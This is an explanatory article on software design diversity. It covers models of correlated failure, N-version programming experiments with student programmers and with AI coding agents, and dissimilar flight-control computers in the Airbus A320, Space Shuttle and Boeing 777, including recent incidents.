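The guarantee also applies only if either version can do the job alone. Suppose three rare demands, X, Y and Z, are equally common. One program fails on X and Y, another on Y and Z, and the third on X and Z. No demand makes all three programs fail, so a system that needs only one working program never fails. But two programs fail on each demand, so a majority-voting system fails on all three demands, 1.5 times as often as any single program. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mix of methods for two-out-of-three systems.

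### What happens when the teams are not isolated

The assumption of random draws matters mainly because it makes the teams' mistakes on any given demand independent. Salako and Strigini's *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (2013) examines what happens when those mistakes are not independent. The model accounts well enough for shared schooling and textbooks, which make certain demands more difficult, but not for an unpredictable event that affects both teams.

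Suppose that in half of all projects the manager sends both teams a badly worded clarification of the specification. The hard demands have a difficulty of 2% in those projects and 0% in the rest. The average is still 1%, but the chance that both versions fail on a hard demand is ½ × 2% × 2%, or 1 in 5,000, which is twice the 1 in 10,000 that the Eckhardt–Lee formula predicts.

A good clarification can be worth sending even if it makes the versions' remaining failures more likely to coincide. Suppose it reduces the difficulty of the hard demands from 1% to 0.1%. The pair becomes more reliable as long as the second version fails in fewer than one in ten of the cases where the first one does. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 partly because isolating the teams would have restricted conversations that help catch mistakes in the requirements. Salako and Strigini object to treating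 this as a choice between complete isolation and no diversity, because limited communication may be better than either.

Back-to-back testing, in which engineers run both versions on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement, creates a similar tension. Popov and Littlewood expect it to make each version more reliable but the two less diverse. As an extreme case, suppose the versions in the first example always give the same wrong answer when both fail, and testing removes every fault that causes a disagreement. Each version improves from one failure in 1,000 demands to one in 100,000. The pair still fails once in 100,000 demands, because the shared faults remain.

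### Wrong specifications and misleading averages

The models count a program as correct if it meets its specification, so they largely leave out errors in the specification itself. If the specification is wrong for one demand in 10,000, every program that follows it fails on those demands, and their difficulty is effectively 100%. The pair in the first example would then fail about 11 times in 100,000 demands instead of once. Functional diversity offers some protection, since a pressure channel and a temperature channel need partly different specifications. But a mistaken analysis of how the reactor behaves could put errors in both specifications.

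The models' results are also averages over all the pairs that teams might have produced. An average of one joint failure in 100,000 demands could mean that every pair fails at that rate, or that 99 pairs in 100 never fail together and the hundredth does so once in 1,000 demands. A plant owner has only one pair and doesn't know which kind it is.

For the same reason, a pair of versions that never fail on the same demand doesn't refute the theory. Eckhardt and Lee compare such a pair to two heads in a row, which don't prove that a coin is biased. Engineers also can't estimate the difficulty function for a new project, because they would need many separately written versions. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the reliability of the pair they built.

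### Why imposing diversity is still a good bet

Managers have to choose development methods before there is any pair of versions to measure. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, argue that managers should usually require a different method for each version. The argument holds even if the methods turn out to have exactly the same weaknesses.

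If either version can do the job alone, the pair is at least as reliable as its better member, so it can miss a reliability target only if both versions miss it. If separate projects build the two versions, whether one meets the target should not affect whether the other does, so the chance that both miss it is the product of their individual chances of missing it. This assumes that the quality of the two projects is independent, which is easier to defend than assuming that the programs fail independently. For a 90% chance that the pair meets the target, each version needs only about a 68% chance.

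Suppose one method produces a version that misses the target 5% of the time and the other 50% of the time, but the manager doesn't know which is which.

| How the manager assigns the methods | Worst-case chance that the pair misses the target |
|---|---|
| Better method for both | 0.25% |
| One version by each method | 2.5% |
| Each team picks a method at random | 7.6% |
| One method for both, picked at random | 12.6% |
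| Worse method for both | 25% |

Using both methods guarantees that one version is built with the better method. Teams choosing their own methods would match this only if each picked the better one about 76% of the time. The actual risk may be lower than the table shows, because two inadequate versions can still form an adequate pair if they fail on different demands.

The comparison assumes that the manager will pay for two versions. Littlewood and colleagues consider it uncertain whether two versions sharing a fixed budget would be more reliable than one version built with all the money.

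Popov and colleagues also acknowledge that strong evidence about which method is better creates a dilemma for the manager. Using the better method for both versions reduces the worst-case risk in this example from 2.5% to 0.25%, but it gives up the chance that a second method would lead to faults that affect different demands. No existing model can predict how much that chance is worth.

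## Experiments on N-version programming, from student programmers to AI coding agents

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on the same inputs, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed the method in the late 1970s as a software counterpart to voting hardware.

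Researchers have since tested two claims about N-version programming that are easy to confuse. The first is that separately written versions fail independently, which experiments consistently contradict, as the Eckhardt–Lee model of varying difficulty would predict. The second is that a combination of versions is more reliable than a single version. This is usually true, but the combination may fail anywhere from slightly to thousands of times less often.

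### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the independence claim directly. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Other researchers had already used the problem, so Knight and Leveson could clear up ambiguities in the specification before the students began. The students could consult textbooks but not each other.

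Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them. They then ran the programs on a million more random inputs and compared the 241 values in each output with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. A single wrong value counted as a failure. They estimated that a million such inputs represented about 20 years of operation.

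The programs were reliable, with six of the 27 never failing and the average program failing about 700 times in the million tests. The published statistics imply that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together, so a shared teacher or classroom can't explain the result.

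Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and in a preliminary analysis about half of them involved two or more programs. One shared mistake concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points. The angle is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two, and zero if it lies at one end. At least two programmers allowed for only one of these cases. Because of this mistake, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times. The first program also failed on every input where the second did.

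A shared mistake doesn't always cause shared failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but two or more of them failed on the same input only eight times. Apparently unrelated mistakes in different parts of two programs also caused both to fail on the same input. Counting shared faults is therefore a poor way to measure independence.

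Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for the problem they had studied. They did not claim that N-version programming never works.

### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) objected that the experiment had not tested N-version programming as they practiced it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote their complaints about a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". The critics also thought 200 tests were too few and the problem too small to allow much diversity. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages that had found few identical faults.

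Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA programmers were also students, although paid ones. The UCLA team had counted faults but had not published how often its programs failed, so its results could not show whether the failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left less room for different designs. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, the 200 tests were in addition to any testing the students had done themselves. Professional experience did not prevent shared failures. One participant with more than ten years of it wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program written by a student who had none.

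Their best evidence came from a larger NASA project. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, 60 programmers at four universities developed and certified 20 versions of an aerospace program. The development method was close to UCLA's, but the versions' failures still weren't independent.

The critics were partly right that the process matters. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 experiment by Cai, Lyu and Vouk in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner development process greatly reduced the number of joint failures. The small size of the 1986 programs, which had at most about 1,000 lines, is also a real limitation. Knight and Leveson thought this size was realistic because few projects could afford to duplicate more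 than their most critical functions.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a system failure. One critic argued that if two of three programs are wrong in different ways, the system has no majority and so produces no wrong answer. Knight and Leveson answered that producing no answer is also a failure. Which view is more useful depends on whether the system has a safe state, since a reactor can shut down when its programs disagree but an aircraft in flight can't.

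### Three ordinary programs or one good one

Three versions cost more than one, so a company could instead spend the whole budget on improving a single program. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that several versions were more reliable and more cost-effective in the long run. In the 1986 data, three programs voting together failed on average about 19 times less often than a single program. Hatton doubted that even the best development methods could improve one program by as much as voting did. He also expected the advantage of voting to grow as programs became more reliable.

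Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, found that the advantage of voting might shrink with a better development process. They imitated such a process by removing the least reliable programs from the 1986 data one at a time. The advantage fell from a factor of 19 to 7, then rose unevenly to 92 when only 12 programs were left, half of which had never failed. These results roughly support Hatton.

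NASA's data showed the opposite trend. The researchers had run those programs under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. In one of the harsher conditions, a single program failed about 6 times in 1,000, and voting reduced the failure rate by a factor of 64. In the mildest, a single program failed about 4 times in 100,000, and voting only halved the rate. A developer who needs very high reliability therefore can't assume that the large gain measured in one project will carry over to another.

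Others reject the economic argument. The blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) cites an analysis by Lui Sha, who found that it is almost always better to spend all the time and money on one implementation. The early experiments could not settle this. Knight and Leveson knew of only one university experiment that had compared N-version programming with another use of the resources, such as more thorough testing.

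### Pairs drawn from millions of programs

With 20 or 27 programs, one unusually bad program can change the averages considerably. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) avoided this problem by using a programming contest website, where people around the world had submitted more than 2.5 million programs for about 1,500 problems. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) analyzed 36,123 programs for one problem.

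Van der Meulen studied pairs of programs, where a pair fails only if both programs fail. For reliable programs, pairing made an undetected failure about 100 times less likely on average. Unreliable programs failed almost independently, but the more reliable the programs were, the more their failures coincided. For programs that each fail once in 10,000 demands, a hundredfold gain is much smaller than the 10,000-fold gain that independent failures would give, but it is still large.

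Mixing programming languages helped only a little more. Pascal programmers made almost no mistakes in one common kind of loop that C and C++ programmers often got wrong, but van der Meulen found no other striking difference in the kinds of mistakes they made.

The programs were short, and most of the programmers were probably university students. People also write and test contest programs differently from safety software, so the hundredfold figure may not apply to a reactor or an aircraft. But the study covers far more problems than the earlier experiments, so it is better evidence that the benefit of diversity extends beyond a single specification.

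### AI coding agents repeat the 1986 experiment

In June 2026, Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models set up to write, run and correct programs. Their paper, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, covers five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). They gave each of the 69 combinations one attempt to implement the original anti-missile specification.

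Forty-eight of the programs passed 200 random tests. Of the 21 rejected attempts, 12 did not produce the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave wrong answers. In the million tests that followed, 27 of the 48 accepted programs never failed, a much larger share than the six of 27 programs in 1986.

The failures still weren't independent. The 429 joint failures were less than four times the 115 expected by chance, compared with ten times in 1986, but one bad program makes this comparison misleading. It failed on 10,469 inputs, so some of its failures would coincide with those of other programs by chance, which raises the expected number. Without it, the published counts imply about 31 expected joint failures and still about 429 actual ones, or fourteen times as many.

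Most of the joint failures apparently came from another geometry mistake. The two conditions that programs most often got wrong require checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. Suppose two points are two meters apart and the third lies halfway between them, ten centimeters off the line. All three fit inside a circle of radius one meter, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of about five meters. A program with this mistake would wrongly decide that the points don't fit inside a three-meter circle.

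The circle mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification, and an ambiguity about angles did cause one less common mistake. But the circle mistake looks like a simple error in geometry, much like the straight-line mistake in 1986.

### How much voting helped

Ron and colleagues also simulated majority voting with every possible trio of the 48 programs. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a trio failed 131 times. They call this result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

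Much of the improvement depends on the one very bad program, which caused 10,469 of about 18,600 failures. Without it, the average is only about 173 failures for a single program and an estimated 123 or so for a trio. The trio estimate assumes that 18 of the 48 programs, including the very bad one, failed on the same 419 inputs and that two others shared ten more failures. With the bad program included, this pattern gives exactly the published number of trios that never failed, 11,844, and the published trio average of 131.

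The table compares this experiment with the 1986 one, using Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's figures for the students' programs. All figures are average failures per million tests, and those in the last column are calculated from the published failure counts.

| Programs | One program | Three voting | Reduction | Three voting, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, all 27 | 698 | 37 | 19 times | 1.1 |
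| Students, without the worst | 354 | 32 | 11 times | 0.3 |
| AI agents, all 48 | 387 | 131 | 3.0 times | 0.3 |
| AI agents, without the worst | 173 | about 123 | 1.4 times | 0.1 |

In every row, voting reduces failures, but far more remain than if the programs failed independently. The AI-written programs failed about half as often as the students' programs, but their trios failed more than three times as often as the students' trios. This comparison is rough because the two experiments may have drawn their random inputs from different distributions.

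Voting did so little for the AI-written programs because too many of them shared one mistake. If 18 of 48 programs fail on an input, a randomly chosen program has a 38% chance of failing on it. A vote among three random programs still has a 31% chance of failing, and a vote among five about 27%. Voting works much better against mistakes that few programs share, such as those behind the other 10,050 failures of the worst program.

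The share of systems that never failed leads to a similar conclusion and doesn't depend on how bad the worst program was. Of the single programs, 56% never failed in the million tests, compared with 68% of the trios. Choosing a random trio instead of a random single program therefore lowers the chance of getting a system with failures from 44% to 32%, a modest improvement for three times as many programs.

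Choosing the right source would have helped more. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed any of the million tests, so each did better than the average trio. But nobody knew this before the tests, and one task is not enough to show that Codex would also do best on others.

Disagreement between programs is also a useful warning. In 85% of the trios that voted for a wrong answer on the 419 inputs, the third program was right. A system with a safe state could avoid those wrong answers by stopping whenever its programs disagreed, but it would also stop when only one program was wrong.

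### Two larger studies of AI-written code

Two studies from July 2026 used more tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs in five languages for 224 contest problems. They gave the models three kinds of instructions, including one that asked for unconventional solutions, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests.

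On ordinary inputs, about 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. On extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed number, the share rose to 72%. Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Voting among five programs eliminated about a quarter of the failures and achieved 44% of the improvement expected if failures had been independent.

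Mixing models helped most. Trios of versions from a single model achieved 27% of the possible improvement, and trios from different models achieved 44%. Mixing languages helped less, and varying the instructions hardly mattered. But the best mixture of two models had a reliability of 0.97, while its stronger member, GPT-OSS, reached 0.98 alone. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise developers to test the best single model before producing several versions.

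The researchers manually inspected about 650 faulty programs and found that programs with the same flaw can fail in different ways. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most shared the flaw of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it.

The study leaves out problems that were very easy or very hard for the models, and it does not include the largest models then available. Its percentages therefore apply to tasks on which the tested models sometimes failed, not to AI-written code in general.

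Like van der Meulen, Almeida and colleagues studied pairs of programs that fail only if both programs fail. For three problems, they compared programs written by 14 models with old contest submissions by human programmers. The table shows, for two of these problems, how many times less often a pair failed than a single program.

| Problem and average failure rate of one program | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If independent |
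|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 (length of a number sequence), 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors (divisibility of factorials), 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

A human program and an AI program usually made the best pair, although neither kind was always better on its own. On the third problem, at an average failure rate of 1 in 100,000, human pairs improved reliability by a factor of 2,093 and AI pairs by a factor of 1,206. In some groups of programs for 3n+1, mixed pairs failed less often than they would have if their programs had failed independently. Littlewood and Miller's model allows for this negative covariance.

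These factors are much larger than those for voting trios, partly because a pair works if either program does. Another reason is that Almeida and colleagues obtained low failure rates by discarding the least reliable programs. They ran 5,000 tests for each of the problems in the table, so any program that failed a test had a measured failure rate of at least 1 in 5,000. For the average failure rate to be 1 in 100,000, at least 95% of the remaining programs must have passed every test. Even if all the others failed on the same input, a pair would fail at most one-twentieth as often as a single program, because few pairs would contain two flawed programs.

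The improvement factor can also make a poor program look valuable. When Almeida and colleagues paired human-written programs for 3n+1 with programs from smaller, openly available models, the factor was more than 2.9 million. They call this figure deceptive because almost all of the pair's reliability came from the human program.

Mixing languages also worked much better here than in the coding-agent experiment. For 3n+1, at an average failure rate of 1 in 20,000, pairing a C++ program with a Java program improved reliability by a factor of about 44,000 for AI-written code and 193 for human code. The two experiments may differ because a misunderstanding of geometry carries over into any language, while mistakes in handling numbers often depend on the language. If so, a developer can't tell how much a second language will help without knowing which mistakes are likely.

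The success of the mixed pairs is easier to explain, because different inputs were difficult for the human and AI programs. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests for 3n+1, about 43% of the human programs failed, but only about 2.5% of the programs by commercial AI models did. However, the human programs date from before programmers commonly used AI, so code that people write today with an AI assistant may share more mistakes with code that an AI writes alone.

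## Dissimilar flight computers in the Airbus and the Space Shuttle

In older airliners, rods, cables and pulleys carry the pilot's movements to the actuators, the hydraulic devices that move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Fly-by-wire replaces these linkages with computers. Airbus' *Safety innovation 1 fly-by-wire (FBW)* (2022) explains that the computers process inputs from the pilot or autopilot and send electrical signals to the actuators. Replacing the linkages saves weight, and engineers can program the computers to prevent a stall or a dangerously high speed. But if every computer stopped and the aircraft had no other linkage, the pilot could not move the control surfaces.

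A faulty flight computer that keeps running can be as dangerous as one that stops. If it wrongly moved the elevators (the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose) to their limit, the aircraft could break up before the crew reacted. Spare computers alone don't prevent this, because a spare takes over only after something has detected the fault.

Experiments with separately written programs measure how often the versions fail together. When Airbus, NASA and Boeing built flight computers, they also had to decide which parts should differ and what should switch between them, and they made different choices.

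### Two kinds of computer in the A320

The Airbus A320 entered service in 1988. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001), who worked on its design at Aérospatiale, the French partner in Airbus, describe it in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*. Five main computers control the aircraft, and any one of them is enough to fly it safely. Two are elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), and three are spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). Ailerons are the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft, and spoilers are panels on top of the wings that reduce lift.

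Thomson-CSF built the ELACs around the 68010 microprocessor, while SFENA and Aérospatiale built the SECs around the 80186. The two types also differ in internal layout, software and functional specification, the detailed description of what each computer has to do.

Each computer contains a command channel and a monitor channel, with separate processors, memories, power supplies and programs. When the pilot pulls the stick back, the command channel of the active computer calculates how far the elevators should move and sends the order to the actuators. The monitor channel does its own calculation and compares the results. It also checks the elevators' actual position against the position it calculated.

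If the difference exceeds a set threshold for longer than a set time, either channel can disconnect the whole computer from the actuators. A standby computer then takes over almost instantly. Both channels go out of use together, so there is no need to identify which one is wrong.

The threshold can't be zero, because the channels read their sensors at slightly different times and the sensors aren't perfectly accurate. It must be wide enough to avoid disconnecting healthy computers, but if it is too wide, real errors will reach the control surfaces. Engineers therefore check how the largest undetected errors would affect the aircraft's handling and structural loads.

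Bishop (1995) points out in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that approximate agreement is good enough for flying because new sensor readings keep correcting small differences. It would not work for railway signals. If two trains approach a junction, one program may correctly stop the first train and another may correctly stop the second, so the programs have to agree on a single answer before anything acts on it.

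The A320 has four flight-control programs, one for each channel of each type of computer, although one could do the job. The command and monitor programs differ so that a mistake in one isn't repeated in the other and missed by the check. The two types of computer, ELAC and SEC, run different programs so that one mistake doesn't shut down all five computers.

Different software in the spare computers can't replace a good check on the active one. Suppose the ELAC command program contains a formula that moves the elevators too far. If the monitor program has the right formula, the active ELAC disconnects. The other ELAC contains the same wrong formula, so it soon disconnects too, and a SEC takes over with different software. But if the command and monitor programs both contained the wrong formula, their outputs would match and the ELAC would keep moving the elevators too far. The SECs would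 stay on standby, even though their programs were right.

A monitor channel can also fail without anyone noticing until the command channel fails too. The computers test themselves at every power-up, which happens at least once a day. By the λT/2 rule for idle equipment, a monitor that fails once per 100,000 hours and is tested every 24 hours would be out of action about 0.01% of the time.

In *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris explain that four computers can control the pitch of the larger A340-600, although three would meet the safety targets. The fourth lets an airline dispatch the aircraft with one computer broken.

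### What the A320's computers share

The two channels inside a computer run different programs on basically the same hardware design, so a flaw in that design could affect both. The ELACs and SECs have different hardware, but this difference has become harder to maintain because, with fewer chip suppliers, two teams choosing parts independently are more likely to choose some of the same ones. Traverse and colleagues report that Airbus now has the teams agree to use different components rather than choose parts independently.

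The two types of computer also share some requirements, despite their separate functional specifications. Both have to control the same aircraft and depend on the manufacturer's understanding of how it flies. The SECs are simpler, without some of the protections against extreme maneuvers, which leaves fewer places for mistakes. But if the engineers misunderstood how the A320 behaves in some rare condition, they could write the same error into both specifications. For most of the flight software, the programmers' specification is a direct copy of the functional specification, which avoids translation errors but passes on any mistake in the original. Bishop suggests functional diversity as a defense against such shared mistakes, where designers have that option.

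All five computers also rely on the same group of sensors. Three units measure airspeed and motion, and the most capable control modes require at least two independent sources that agree. After enough sensor failures, the computers switch to simpler modes. But if two sensors gave the same wrong reading, using different software in the computers would not correct it.

The actuators need hydraulic pressure, whichever computer controls them. The A320 has three hydraulic circuits, and one is enough to control the aircraft. In August 2026 an Air India A320 apparently lost hydraulic pressure, and some of its main controls briefly stopped responding. The aircraft dropped about 300 feet and 24 people were injured, according to CNA's *Air India A320 briefly lost key flight controls, Airbus analysis shows* (2026). The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the loss registered in all three circuits. The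 Airbus analysis is preliminary, but its findings illustrate a failure that no combination of flight computers could correct.

Airbus reduces other shared causes of failure by separating equipment. The computers are in three different places, and some cables run under the floor while others run overhead or through the cargo compartment. Two electrical networks have no common point in normal operation. If all the computers fail, the pilots can still use mechanical linkages to the rudder and the horizontal stabilizer, the large adjustable surface that carries the elevators, but these controls still need hydraulic pressure.

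### The Space Shuttle's fifth computer

NASA's Space Shuttle, which first flew in 1981, had five computers of the same model. During launch and landing, four ran identical primary software written by IBM. The fifth ran a smaller backup program, written separately by Rockwell, the company that built the Shuttle. The Shuttle had no mechanical backup controls, so the crew could not have survived the loss of all five computers during launch or landing.

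The Shuttle's four primary computers ran in sync and sent their commands on separate channels. The main actuators combined the four commands by force, so three correct channels could overpower a wrong one. The final vote therefore took place in the hardware that used the result, as Saltzer and Kaashoek recommend. The computers also compared their results, and the crew could switch off one whose results differed from the others.

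Having four primary computers protected the Shuttle from random failures. Before the ninth mission landed in 1983, two of them failed within minutes of each other, and the crew still landed without using the backup software. The backup was there in case of mistakes in the primary software, which all four computers ran.

To engage the backup, an astronaut had to decide that the primary system had failed and press a button on the hand controller. This avoided the risk that an automatic switch could engage the backup by mistake, but during launch the crew might have had only seconds to decide. The different software also could not protect against a design flaw in the hardware, because all five computers used the same hardware.

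No crew engaged the backup in flight during the Space Shuttle's 135 missions. This record is consistent with a very reliable primary system, but also with a fairly unreliable one. If the primary software had a 1% chance per mission of a failure that required the backup, there would still be about a one in four chance of completing 135 missions without such a failure.

### The delayed launch of April 1981

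The backup software delayed the first Shuttle mission by two days. On April 10, 1981, about 20 minutes before the planned launch, the backup computer could not synchronize with the primary ones. John Garman, a NASA software manager, described the cause in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981).

To be ready to take over at any moment, the backup had to follow the flight without interfering, so it listened as the primary computers requested data from the sensors. It expected each request at a particular time and ignored data that arrived at the wrong time, because a failing primary system might have produced it.

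The backup software ran its tasks in fixed time slots, while the primary software ran tasks by priority. IBM's programmers had to adapt the primary software so that its requests came at times the backup could predict.

Two changes to the primary software's startup code, made a year or more before the launch, had accidentally created a 1 in 67 chance that the first primary computer would schedule some of its work one cycle out of step with the rest when technicians switched it on. The other primary computers then copied its timing. The error occurred before the first launch attempt, so some data reached the backup computer a cycle early and the backup ignored it.

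The four primary computers agreed with one another throughout, so comparing them could not have revealed the error. The separately written program revealed it, but the error mattered mainly because that program depended on exact timing. Once the engineers understood the cause, they restarted the primary computers with the correct timing, and the Shuttle launched on April 12.

An error that occurs in 1 of 67 startups is easy to miss. Fifty startups would have had only about a 53% chance of producing it, and testers could have run the software for thousands of hours after a good startup without seeing it. The programs therefore still had to be tested together, even though they were written separately, and those tests had to include the few moments when the programs first connected.

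### One main program for the Boeing 777

Boeing's 777, which entered service in 1995, has three primary flight computers. Each contains three channels built around different processors, from Intel, Motorola and AMD. Boeing also used different compilers, the programs that translate source code into processor instructions. But the channels run largely the same application software, which calculates how to move the control surfaces. Y. C. Yeh, one of Boeing's designers, described the arrangement in *Triple-Triple Redundant 777 Primary Flight Computer* (1996).

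Boeing bought processors and compilers that its engineers could not check completely, so using three different types of each gave some protection against hidden faults. The company had more control over the application software and preferred to concentrate on one version. It also wanted its engineers to discuss requirements freely, which isolated teams could not have done.

A European experiment, the Project on Diverse Software, supports part of Boeing's reasoning. Bishop reports that teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection program. When the researchers compared the programs, every fault they found came from gaps or ambiguities in the requirements. Better discussion of the requirements might have prevented those faults. But five of the seven faults each appeared in only one program, because the teams had interpreted the text differently, so a majority vote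 could have masked them. The experiment therefore supports both free communication and separate programs.

Boeing provided backups for the application software. If the primary computers fail, simpler analog electronics can pass the pilot's commands to the actuators, and cables still control the stabilizer and some spoilers. The table compares what still works in each design after a failure, assuming the computers or the crew detect it.

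| What goes wrong | Airbus A320 | Space Shuttle | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One computer breaks down | Another computer | The remaining primary computers | Another computer |
| A processor design has a fault | Computers with a different processor | Nothing, because all five were the same model | Channels with different processors |
| The main program has a mistake | The other type of computer | The backup program | Analog electronics and cables |
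| Every program follows the same wrong requirement | Mechanical rudder and stabilizer controls | Nothing | Analog electronics and cables |

The A320 and 777 take different approaches to software, but both have a simple way to fly without the digital computers. They differ mainly in how much capability remains after a software error disables the main program. The A320 still has digital computers with full control of the aircraft, while the 777 has only its simpler backups.

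### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, and four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa and landed safely. These details come from the US investigators' account, republished by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025).

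The preliminary notice from France's accident investigation bureau (BEA), *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, states that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. According to the notice, it probably happened during a switchover between ELACs, but the notice does not establish whether the switchover caused the pitch-down or was a response to the same fault. JetBlue's service report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, identifies the second ELAC as the cause, and mechanics replaced that computer.

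Airbus traced the problem to a version of the ELAC software called L104. It warned airlines in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) that solar flares could make an ELAC malfunction if it ran L104 on type B hardware. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier software for type B hardware did not have this weakness, and neither did any version for type E.

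Radiation can change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. Daniels (2026) writes in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that aircraft designers expect this. Since a single particle normally affects only one channel, the other channels can detect or outvote the error. Programmers can also store several copies of important values. Daniels, a safety engineer, worked on landing-gear software for the Airbus A380 that kept three copies so that it could replace a damaged value with a good one.

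Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that the computer's monitor channel did not check, without enough protection in the software itself. The US investigators describe the ELAC software design only as a possible contributing factor.

The radiation would have been a random event, but the software's vulnerability to it was systematic because every copy of L104 shared it. Replacing one ELAC with another running L104 therefore could not remove the danger. On November 28 Airbus told airlines to install the previous version, L103+, on both ELACs before the next flight, a job of about three hours. European and US regulators made the change mandatory the same day. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, reported that about 6,000 jets might be affected. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550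 of 2,007 US-registered aircraft might need the change.

The European rule allowed an affected aircraft up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. In July 2026 regulators replaced the emergency order with EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which still bans L104 on the affected aircraft but allows other approved versions as well as L103+. Because the older version was still available, airlines could use it while Airbus developed a new one.

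The aircraft's redundancy limited the effects of the incident. The autopilot stayed on, the crew kept control and the aircraft lost little altitude. But the aircraft still pitched down for several seconds, and the SECs' different software could not help while an ELAC was still in control. Airbus and the regulators did not treat the mild outcome as proof that the protection was adequate, because the same weakness could have moved the elevators further.

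### Two rescues in 40 million hours

Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft had flown more than 40 million hours by 2006. Traverse and colleagues report two flights in that time on which having two types of computer helped. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and both ELACs overheated and stopped. Some ELACs contained a component from a batch that could not tolerate the full temperature range in its specification. On an A340, an unusual fault in a single component temporarily stopped all three primary computers, which the crew could then reset. In both cases the other type of computer kept working.

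In both events, diversity prevented the loss of all the flight computers. Two events in 40 million hours is a rate of one per 20 million hours, which is 50 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. If both flights would have crashed without the second type of computer, diversity was essential to meeting that limit. But the A320 also had its mechanical backup, and the A340's computers recovered after a reset, so the aircraft might have survived anyway.

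Both problems were also in the hardware, so they show the value of building the computers from different parts but provide no evidence about separately written software. Two computers with different components and the same program might have done just as well on those flights.

The absence of crashes is even weaker evidence. No fatal accident to an A320 or a 777 is known to have resulted from a software mistake that disabled all its flight computers. But suppose diverse software reduces the rate of such accidents from one per 100 million flight hours to one per billion. An aircraft type without diverse software would still have a 67% chance of flying 40 million hours with no such accident, compared with 96% for a type with it, so a clean record would be likely either way.

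Comparing Airbus with Boeing doesn't show how much dissimilar software improves safety, because their aircraft also differ in their backups, their testing and the routes they fly. Airbus also tried to make each program as well as possible, and Briere and colleagues describe dissimilarity as an extra precaution on top of that effort. If the effort made serious mistakes rare, the dissimilar software may have had very few chances to help, and the accident record isn't enough to separate its effect from that of careful programming.

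## Fail-safe, fail-operational and graceful degradation

A fail-safe system goes into a harmless state when it fails. For example, a train with a computer fault can stop. A fail-operational system keeps doing its job after a failure, usually because a spare takes over. When the two channels of an A320 flight computer disagree, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. Graceful degradation means losing performance in steps as parts fail, so that the most important functions last longest.

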